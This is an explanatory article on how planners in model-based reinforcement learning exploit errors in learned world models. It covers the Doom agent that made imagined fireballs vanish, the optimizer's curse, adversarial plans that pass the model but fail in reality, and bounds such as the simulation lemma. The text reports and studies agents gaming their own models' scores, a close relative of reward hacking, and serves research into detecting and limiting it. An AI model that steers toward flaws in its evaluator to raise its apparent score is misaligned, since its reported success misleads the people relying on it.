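# Planners that exploit errors in learned simulators and world models

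## What it means to plan inside a model and exploit its errors

Model exploitation is a failure of artificial intelligence systems that test their actions in a model of the world before taking them. Because no such model is exact, a procedure that searches it for the highest-scoring behaviour tends to pick behaviour that the model scores too highly, and which does worse in reality than its score indicated. The problem arises mainly in model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to decide what to do. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) called it planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In robotics it contributes to the reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical machine.

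### States, actions and rollouts

A motorised cart has to cross a warehouse to its charging dock. Its state is everything that matters about its situation at one moment, here its position, heading and speed. Ten times a second it takes an action, which sets the motor and brakes and changes the state. Each step receives a reward, for example +10 for reaching the dock, −50 for hitting a shelf and −0.1 for every step on the way, to penalise slow trips. The return is the total reward over the trip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

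*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

A world model is a learned substitute for T. The cart's engineers would log thousands of drives and train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces an imagined drive, called a rollout. A planner might generate a thousand sequences of fifty actions, roll each one out, add up the predicted rewards and keep the best sequence. Its horizon is then fifty steps. The engineers could also use the model in place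 of the warehouse while a learning algorithm improves a policy over millions of imagined steps. Both methods search for whatever the model scores highest, so both have the same problem.

A thousand trial drives in the real warehouse would take weeks and damage some shelves. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on physical robots as slow, expensive, hard to reset and sometimes unsafe, and Levine and colleagues add that trial and error can also do damage in healthcare and driving. Even where the real environment is a program, a learned copy can take less computation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, note that each step of an ordinary simulator may require solving complex physics equations, while a learned model can work on compressed descriptions of the scene. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*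 (2026) recommends more generally using real interaction to gather data and to test, and doing the optimising inside the model.

### The Doom experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, followed that recipe in full, training an agent for a fragment of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. In this fragment, Take Cover, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player can only dodge. The return is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved when the average return over 100 consecutive attempts is above 750.

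They began by recording 10,000 rollouts of a policy that moved at random. They used those frames to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to 64 numbers. The world model was a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) with about 1.7 million parameters. It predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies, based on the current 64 numbers, the action and its own memory. The trained policy was a linear rule with only 1,088 parameters that reads the compressed frame and the network's memory. An evolutionary algorithm tuned it by testing 64 variants at a time and scoring each on its average survival over 16 rollouts inside the world model.

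In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in Doom itself. The network had learned an approximate version of the game from random play. It could not track the number of monsters correctly, and some sequences of movements led it to predict a harmless room. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute part of this to the agent's access to the network's memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables.

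Their remedy was noise. The network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, a mixture of five bell curves, and the simulated game draws the next frame from it. A temperature setting, τ, controls the draw. Near zero it nearly always yields the likeliest outcome, at 1 it follows the learned distribution, and above 1 it exaggerates the randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then ran them in the real game:

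| Temperature τ | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Selecting the temperature by the agent's score in the model would have led to a choice of 0.10, which produced an agent no better than random play in the actual environment. The agent that did best in the actual environment had one of the lowest scores in the model.

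Adding noise helped partly by making the model more accurate. As Ha and Schmidhuber also explain in *World Models* (2018), the longer version of the paper, the imagined monsters never fire at τ = 0.10, whatever the agent does. The model's samples never come from the part of the mixture in which fireballs form, a fault called mode collapse. Nothing in that world can kill the agent, so nearly every policy scores close to 2,100 and the evolutionary search has nothing to select on. The resulting agent has learned little, so the most striking row of the table is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence, because the agent's own movements caused the false prediction.

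Noise also makes it harder to exploit the model by steering the network into one peculiar internal state, because the network no longer reaches that state reliably. Such a manoeuvre will work on some draws and fail on others, while ordinary dodging works on most of them, so a search that averages over 16 rollouts will come to favour dodging. Too much noise makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, which explains the lower average at a temperature of 1.30, although that agent's scores also varied much less. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, but tuning it requires the scores in the right-hand column, which can only be obtained by playing the real game.

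### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the estimate for the recommended project will be too high on average, because a project is more likely to be ranked first if its value has been overestimated.

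Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof. The chosen plan's true value can be no higher than that of the truly best plan, and its estimated value can be no lower. The chosen plan is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best plan is. Since the best plan's error averages zero, the chosen plan's overestimate averages at least zero.

Suppose every plan is worth 0 and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the planner picks the best-looking of N plans, the predicted value of its choice is the largest of N random draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average of that maximum as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. The model therefore overestimates the chosen plan by an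 average of about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

The disappointment grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of N, and two things reduce it further. First, the planner rarely misorders plans whose true values differ widely. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options spaced three standard deviations of error apart, the analyst picks the right one 98% of the time and the disappointment nearly disappears. Second, errors shared by all the candidates don't affect the choice. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that, in planners that work from images, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the models' scoring errors came from a constant shared by every plan from a given state. The planner is still exposed to errors that differ from plan to plan when the plans are nearly tied.

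### When more search does harm

So far the curse leads only to disappointment, because a planner choosing among plans all worth 0 loses nothing by choosing the most overrated one. Now suppose the plans' true values are spread around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 1 for every plan. Searching more candidates still helps. The winner of 1,000 candidates looks worth 4.6 and is worth 2.3. Half the apparent gain is error, but the planner has still done better than it would have with 100 candidates.

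Now suppose the model's errors are uneven. It predicts the values of 99% of plans perfectly, and those values are again spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% of plans lie in a region where the model is inaccurate. Each has a true value of −5, and the model's error there has a standard deviation of 10.

| Candidates | Even errors: predicted value of the chosen plan | Even errors: true value | 1% badly modelled: predicted value | 1% badly modelled: true value |
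|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.4 | −3.9 |

In the bottom row, the best well-modelled plan among a thousand candidates is worth about 3.2. A bad plan beats it if its error exceeds 8.2, which is 0.82 standard deviations of the error in that region and happens about one time in five. The thousand candidates include about ten bad plans, so the chance that none of them beats the best well-modelled plan is only 13%. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages 0.13 × 3.2 + 0.87 × (−5), or about −3.9, whereas a plan picked at random would average −0.05. With these numbers, searching around thirty candidates gives the best outcome, and each additional candidate lowers the expected true value while raising the predicted value.

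The badly judged plans need not even be worse on average. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes whose true effects are all drawn from the same distribution. The evaluator's errors are four times as large for half the programmes as for the rest. A programme from the less accurately judged half came first in 93% of rankings, and ignoring that half entirely saved nearly twice as many lives as following the ranking. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, pulling less reliable estimates harder. In titotal's simulation, this means multiplying the more reliable estimates by 0.8 and the less reliable ones by 0.2. This works almost perfectly there, but it requires knowing which estimates are unreliable and by how much.

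Real planners show a milder version of this pattern. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) refined a simulated maze robot's planned actions step by step to reduce the predicted distance from a goal, then carried out the plans from the same starting states. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after ten steps of refinement and to 22.8 after thirty, then rose to 23.4 after ninety. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Nearly all the improvement came in the first ten steps, and the last sixty did slight harm, far short of the collapse in the bottom row of the table. How close a planner comes to that collapse depends on how inaccurate its model is in its worst region and how easily the search can reach that region.

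### Where the badly modelled regions come from

Learned models have such regions because their training data cover only some situations. Suppose the warehouse cart's log holds only drives by careful operators at walking pace. The log has no examples of the cart at full speed on the polished floor in front of the dock, so the network extrapolates from the slower drives and predicts normal braking. The planner picks a full-speed approach because it saves several seconds, and the cart slides into a shelf.

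This is distribution shift, in which a policy moves into situations unlike those the model was trained on. Levine and colleagues count it among the central challenges of learning from a fixed set of data. Any change of behaviour causes some shift, because a new policy visits new states. Search steers the policy towards unfamiliar states whose value the model overestimates and away from those whose value it underestimates. The underestimates then go uncorrected, because the policy doesn't visit the states that would reveal them. A good fit to the training data gives little protection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that optimisation can exploit the prediction errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data. Those data can also be narrow. The Doom network was trained only on the play of someone moving at random, and a random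 player seldom performs the same purposeful sequence of sidesteps for long.

Long rollouts make matters worse because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so a mistake at one step carries into all the later ones. How fast the error grows depends on the system's dynamics, so the same one-step accuracy can be enough for one system and far too low for another. Suppose the cart model misplaces the cart by 1 centimetre per step, always in the same direction, and the cart's dynamics multiply any existing deviation by a factor L at each step. After k steps the error is (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) centimetres, or k centimetres when L is exactly 1. Over fifty steps that is half a metre at L = 1 and more than two metres at L = 1.05. At L = 0.9 the motion corrects itself, and the error never passes 10 centimetres.

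Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, reports that learned models predict single steps well even for policies somewhat different from the one that gathered the data, and that they improve with more data. Over a 450-step rollout, however, one such model's predictions lose the recognisable rhythm of the simulated body's movement. Once a rollout drifts, the model must predict from states that may never occur in reality, where its errors are likely to be larger, and these errors make the rollout drift further. A longer horizon also gives the planner more plans to choose from. With three possible moves per step, as in the Doom task, there are 59,049 plans of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty.

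### Three views, and a harder kind of simulator

Researchers disagree about how much of a problem exploitation is. Some see it as the default, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supports this view with a proof that exploitation, formally defined, is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Others think it can be contained, for instance by the short rollouts Janner recommends or by the limits Arumugam and colleagues put on the plans a planner may consider. A third view is that people blame model error for failures that have other causes. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on some tasks the model would have ranked a working plan first if the search had tried it.

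With carts and video games, someone can settle the disagreement by running the plan. This is harder when the simulator stands in for people. Language models can play customers, voters or legislators, and a planner can rehearse a negotiating strategy or a policy proposal against them any number of times. A strategy that wins in rehearsal may reflect something true about legislatures, or it may exploit a simulator error, like the step to the left that puts out fireballs. The planner will usually get only one attempt with the real legislature. How much of the rehearsed success would carry over depends on what kinds of errors these simulators make and whether a search would find them.

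## The case that search finds a model's flaws

Researchers who regard exploitation as the default attribute it to search itself. They argue that the longer a planner searches an imperfect model, the more likely it is to settle on a plan whose value the model overestimates. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) call exploitation "essentially unavoidable for imperfect models". They illustrate it with a maze in which an agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by going through a wall.

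If they are right, more search should, past some point, improve the predicted result but worsen the true one. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by running a planner and executing its current plan after every round of search.

### Earlier observations

Before the test, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) had already described planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model, in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. A planner adjusts actions until a neural network predicts a good outcome, much as an attacker typically adjusts an image until a network misclassifies it.

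Boney and colleagues trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor running under conventional controllers. They then used the network to plan 30 hours of valve settings to raise production by 30%. The planning took 10,000 rounds of gradient-based search, which shifts all the settings each round in the direction that most improves the predicted result. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the pressure exceeded its limit and the reactor strayed far from its predicted course.

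The planners did not exploit the model when balancing a pole on a cart, a task with one control. They did when controlling a running "half-cheetah" with six controls, and gradient-based search exploited the model much more than a method based on random sampling. Tian and colleagues cite the paper for a case in which the true return falls as planning continues while the predicted return stays high.

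*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning in learned models with planning in the true simulator on five tasks. One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The learned model handled collisions between the ball and cup in ordinary rollouts, but the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would go through the bottom of the cup. For a humanoid that had to stand, the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the body would float in mid-air.

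Planning failed outright only on the humanoid task. On the other four tasks, including the ball and cup, planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true simulator. A planner can evidently find absurd plans and still do well overall, so the anecdotes don't show how often extra search spoils a plan that worked.

### The cross-entropy method

Tian and colleagues used released world models that plan from images. Such a model encodes a camera image as a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change when the agent acts. The agent receives a picture of the goal. A plan's predicted distance is the distance between the encoding the model predicts for the end of the plan and the encoding of the goal picture, and smaller is better. Its true distance is measured the same way, but using the simulator's image after the plan has run. In the main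 tests, each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model made one prediction per block.

The main planner was the cross-entropy method, a common way of searching by random sampling:

1. The planner starts with a broad bell curve for each number in the plan.
2. It draws 300 plans from these curves.
3. It rolls out each plan in the world model and computes the predicted cost.
4. It keeps the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost and discards the rest.
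5. It moves each bell curve to the average of those 30 plans and sets the width to match their spread.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done 30 iterations, then returns the centre of the final curves as its plan.

In early iterations the plans differ widely in quality, so which 30 survive depends largely on real differences between them. As the curves narrow, the plans become more alike and the model's errors affect the selection more. Refitting also adds a risk that a single draw of 9,000 plans would not have, because each new batch is centred on the survivors of the last. The search can therefore move step by step into a badly modelled region that the first 300 plans hardly touched.

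Tian and colleagues executed 50 plans from a given iteration to measure how much of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. On average, 85% did at iteration 10 and 44% did at iteration 20.

### Working plans that the planner gives up

The clearest result comes from Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues ran 148 Wall problems with a world model called DINO-WM. The planner's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose.

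Another model, LeWM, showed the same divergence, but its success rate fell much less. It went from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door. Across the three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but misses the goal when the agent carries it out. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of the problems it solves at some iteration for which its final plan fails. On Wall, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems but ended with a failing plan on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

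They computed the rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some of these combinations used a second sampling planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages the sampled plans and gives more weight to those that score well.

| Task | World model | Planner | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
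| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 7% |
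| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 0% |

The rate overstates the net harm, because a search also gains some problems as it loses others. On Cube, the final plans failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but they solved only about eight fewer than the plans from the best single iteration. Some of these changes could be chance, since a plan can land just inside or just outside the margin for success. But Tian and colleagues could compare the predicted costs of the working and failing plans on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower cost every time, so the planner was following the model's scores when it gave up the working plan.

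### Why simple filters miss the bad plans

Some of the failing plans contain actions larger than any in the training data, so one possible fix is to clip every action to the training range. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated the adversarial plans but lowered overall success from 0.77 to 0.70. Clipping limits each action separately, so it can't exclude a plan that combines ordinary actions in a way the model mispredicts.

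Another filter is a novelty score, which flags predicted states that look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested whether several such scores could distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked, on problems the planner had solved at some point. They report the probability that a score ranks a failing plan above a working one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, while the predicted cost scored 0.51 and 0.55.

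These scores fail because they are computed from the prediction, which the planner has been optimising. The search pushes the predicted ending towards the goal, and the goal resembles scenes in the training data. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the plans did not produce those endings when executed.

### The round-trip check

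A plan's actions provide a piece of evidence that an adversarial image lacks. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real data to infer the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, the world model predicts states from a candidate plan's actions, and the small network infers actions from those predicted states. If the plan specifies a move of ten units and the network infers a move of five, the mismatch counts against the plan.

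The models predict only one state per five actions, which complicates the comparison. Three steps right followed by two left can end in the same place as two left followed by three right, so the states at either end of a block don't reveal the order. They may still reveal the total. On TwoRoom, a network that inferred the sum of the five actions explained 96% of the variance in held-out data, while one that inferred the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. The check therefore compares sums:

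adjusted cost = ĉ + β × (σ(ĉ) / σ(r)) × r

Here ĉ is the plan's predicted cost and r is its average squared mismatch over the five blocks. The ratio of standard deviations σ, taken over the plans in the current iteration, puts them on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch matters. The check only has to add more to a bad plan's cost than the model's error took off, so it can work without identifying the bad plan outright.

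With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. The adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%. MPPI with the JEPA-WM model on Wall reached the highest final score, rising from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. Stopping the search early, at an iteration chosen on separate problems, gave success of only 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube.

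Planners with low adversarial rates did not improve significantly with the check, and some did worse. JEPA-WM dropped from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT. Longer searches can also still reduce success with the check in place. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65, perhaps because the longer search found failing plans that also pass the check. Boney and colleagues had warned more generally that a network added to stop the planner from exploiting model errors has its own weaknesses, which the planner may exploit.

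### The faulty labels behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the accompanying position labels. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. The adversarial plans exploit this error by using actions that are too large.

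Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels reduced the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 0.82 without any check on the plans. Fine-tuning on the original labels had almost no effect.

This makes Wall weaker evidence that exploitation is inevitable, since repairing the data removed the worst of it. The case also shows how a planner can expose a fault that ordinary testing misses. The faulty model's error on held-out data looked normal because held-out data drawn from the same source contain the same wrong labels. Four of the seven combinations with high rates involve Wall. The losses on Cube and Reacher must have other causes, and those on Cube are fairly small.

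### Other tests of longer search

Several other experiments from late 2026 support parts of the argument. Liu and colleagues, whose maze robot stopped making real progress while its predicted progress continued, also tested how well their model could rank plans from different sources. They executed sets of eight plans from identical starting states. For plans from recorded behaviour, the model's ranking correlated at 0.41 with the real outcomes, and it picked the best of the eight 27% of the time. For plans produced by prolonged search, the ranking was no better than guessing, with a correlation of −0.03 and the best plan picked 12% of the time. The plan chosen from the search results still ended closer to the goal than the one chosen from the recordings, because the recorded plans had not been aimed at that goal.

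Jia and colleagues gave the cross-entropy method four times as many samples on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but reductions in predicted cost were not associated with reductions in real cost. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with one model and rose from 27 to 34 with another, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. On PushT, the same increase in samples raised successes with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 out of 96, which is consistent with the low adversarial rates for PushT in the table.

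*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the effort spent on one decision and held the rest of the episode's planning rules fixed. The agent solved 9 of 16 tasks with 4 rounds of improvement, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12. In the two tasks lost, the longer search had found a plan with a lower predicted cost. Both losses came from one of the eight scenes, so the result is weak evidence.

Experiments with rounding errors help show which errors a planner can exploit. Engineers often store a model's numbers at low precision to make it run faster, which means rounding them. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) compares rounding to the nearest value, which repeats the same error every time, with rounding up or down at random. Under the fixed scheme, planning success fell by as much as 100 percentage points, although in most of the affected cases the model's one-step error was no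 larger than under a random scheme where planning worked well. The size of the error mattered less than whether it persisted from one iteration to the next and whether the candidates shared it. A search can home in on an error only if it is still there at the next iteration, which is also one reason noise helped in the Doom experiment.

### Where search does little harm

After the same kind of prolonged search, six of the thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested lose at most 8% of the problems they solve, and two lose none. Serious exploitation is therefore common in these systems but far from universal. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and leaving planners with low rates unchanged.

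A failure can also have more than one cause. Jia and colleagues examined DINO-WM on Wall and found that in 19 of 25 failures, a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than any plan in the planner's final batch. This is compatible with what Tian and colleagues saw, because a planner can abandon a working plan for an overrated one and also miss another working plan with a lower predicted cost than either.

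Replanning corrects some of the damage, because an agent that carries out part of a plan, observes where it is and plans again can recover from a bad start. On TwoRoom this raised success from 0.77 to 0.85, and on Wall the agent reached 0.88 with its second plan. Shorter searches also helped on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans begin to deteriorate. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 0.64 to 0.70, while replanning with the round-trip check reached 0.81. Since most benchmarks report success with replanning, a published score can be good even when many single searches end in failing plans, from which an agent with only one attempt could not recover.

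The most direct measurement of a planner that appears not to exploit its model's errors comes from *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026). They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a single motor must swing a two-link pendulum upright, and found only small differences over ten test episodes for each of three trained agents. They suggest that the short horizon of 15 steps and replanning at every step explain the result, and caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. Benchmarks class the task as hard because its motion is chaotic, but it has only one control, so a planner has few ways to combine actions. The same is true of the pole-balancing cart, with which Boney and colleagues had no trouble.

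Dream-MPC also searched very little. It starts from five plans proposed by a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step, which takes 75 model predictions per decision, while the cross-entropy search on Wall used 45,000 per plan. The small gap shows that a planner can use a learned model without noticeably exploiting its errors, but it doesn't show what happens when the planner searches much more.

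## What has been proved about imperfect models

The experiments on longer search measured what particular planners did with particular models. Theorists instead assume that a model is wrong by a given amount and work out how wrong its estimate of a policy's value can be.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the basic result, now called the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The lemma compares the value (expected return) of the same policy in the model and in reality.

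Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly, so only its predictions of the next state are wrong. Let δ be the share of probability that the model misplaces in the state and action where it does worst. If the warehouse cart really has an 80% chance of stopping in time and the model predicts 90%, the model misplaces 0.1 of the probability there. The discount factor γ sets an effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The largest possible return is also h. The lemma then reads:

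|predicted value − true value| ≤ γ × δ × h²

The horizon enters twice because a longer rollout has more steps at which the model can mispredict the next state, and each such error can make all the later rewards wrong. Errors in the predicted rewards alone add up over the steps but don't change which states the rollout visits, so their effect grows only in proportion to h.

For long horizons the formula gives impossible numbers. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They tracked the overlap between the predicted and true distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, and this leads to a smaller limit:

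|predicted value − true value| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.01, the two limits compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error can therefore grow with the square of the horizon only while it is small compared with the largest return. It can't exceed the largest return, so at longer horizons it can grow only about in proportion to the horizon. Lobel and Parr show that the second limit can't be improved without further assumptions by giving an example that reaches it. In their example, a machine earns 1 at every step for ever, but the model gives it a probability δ of breaking down permanently at each step.

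Both limits apply to a policy fixed in advance. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit. With a horizon of 10 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.7 out of a possible 10.

Using the lemma requires knowing the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those not in the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that instead uses the average error on the data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This term accounts for the distribution shift that a planner causes, but the effect of model error still grows with the square of the horizon.

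### Planning over a shorter horizon than the task's

A planner can shorten its horizon by choosing its policy with a smaller discount factor than the one used to score it. This cannot raise the score when the model is exact, but Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it often does when the model is estimated from little data.

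Jiang and colleagues' explanation rests on counting policies. A planner with a horizon of one step takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known, errors in the transition model don't affect its choice. At longer horizons the best policy also depends on where each action leads, so different transition models can make different policies optimal. Jiang and colleagues proved that the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model never falls as the horizon grows. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, this number starts at 1 and eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more candidates has more chances to find one that fits chance patterns in a small data set, just as a flexible curve can fit the noise in a few measurements. Arumugam and colleagues later named this planner overfitting.

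Jiang and colleagues also put a limit on the loss from planning with horizon h when the task's own horizon is h_task. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is:

loss ≤ (h_task − h) + 2h² × √( ln(2 × S × A × N / p) / 2n )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and p is the probability that the limit fails. The first term accounts for the loss from a short planning horizon and shrinks as h grows. The second accounts for the loss from errors in the model. It grows with h and shrinks with more data, so the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

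Jiang and colleagues ran experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and a task horizon of 100 steps. They estimated each model from between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. As the planning horizon grew, the loss fell and then rose. The best planning horizon averaged less than three steps at every amount of data, though it rose as the data increased. They saw the same pattern with a tree-search planner that had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of paths through it. An intermediate depth always did best, and that depth increased with the number of paths.

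Arumugam and colleagues repeated the main experiment and compared it with the formula. According to the formula, a single-step horizon is best below 50,000 observations of each action in each state, and the full horizon is best above 900,000. In the experiments, the U-shape appeared with about 25 observations or fewer, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect correctly but is off by orders of magnitude on the amount of data at which it occurs. They also kept the full horizon and restricted the planner to policies that act at random part of the time. The resulting curve was almost a mirror image of the first, which suggests that the horizon matters largely because it limits how closely a policy can fit the model.

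A recent learned world model also performed best at moderate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a cross-entropy planner on four control tasks, changing only its horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the standard horizon of 6. Some of that loss may come from the search, since the same number of samples covers long plans more thinly than short ones.

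### Exploitation as a misranked pair

The simulation lemma limits how far a predicted value can be from the true one. A planner, however, only needs the model to put policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, therefore defines exploitation by ranking. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

true value of π > true value of π′, but predicted value of π < predicted value of π′.

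For the cart, π might approach the dock at walking pace and π′ at full speed. A model that predicted exactly half the true return of every policy would get every value wrong without being exploitable.

The main theorem shows that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies have equal value in the model, or all have equal value in reality. The theorem applies when the set of policies under consideration includes some policy and all those reached by small changes to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state meets this condition. Excluding poor or erratic policies doesn't avoid the result, because the condition also holds for the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best, however narrow, and for the set of almost deterministic policies.

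The proof compares the slopes of the true and predicted returns. Suppose the cart's policy has two adjustable settings, its probability of taking the short aisle and its probability of braking early. In reality, raising the short-aisle probability by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the return, and raising the early-braking probability by one point adds 0.01. The model swaps these two figures. It still correctly predicts that both changes are improvements. But if the short-aisle probability falls by one point and the early-braking probability rises by one, the true return falls by 0.01 while the predicted return rises by 0.01, so the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair.

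These rates of change make up the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. Wherever the model's gradient and the true one point in different directions, some small change of policy raises the policy's value in the model and lowers its true value. This can be avoided only if the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the neighbourhood. The harder half of the proof shows that the gradients must then be aligned everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and for such functions alignment throughout one small region implies alignment everywhere. The model then ranks all policies in their true order, which is the first of the special cases.

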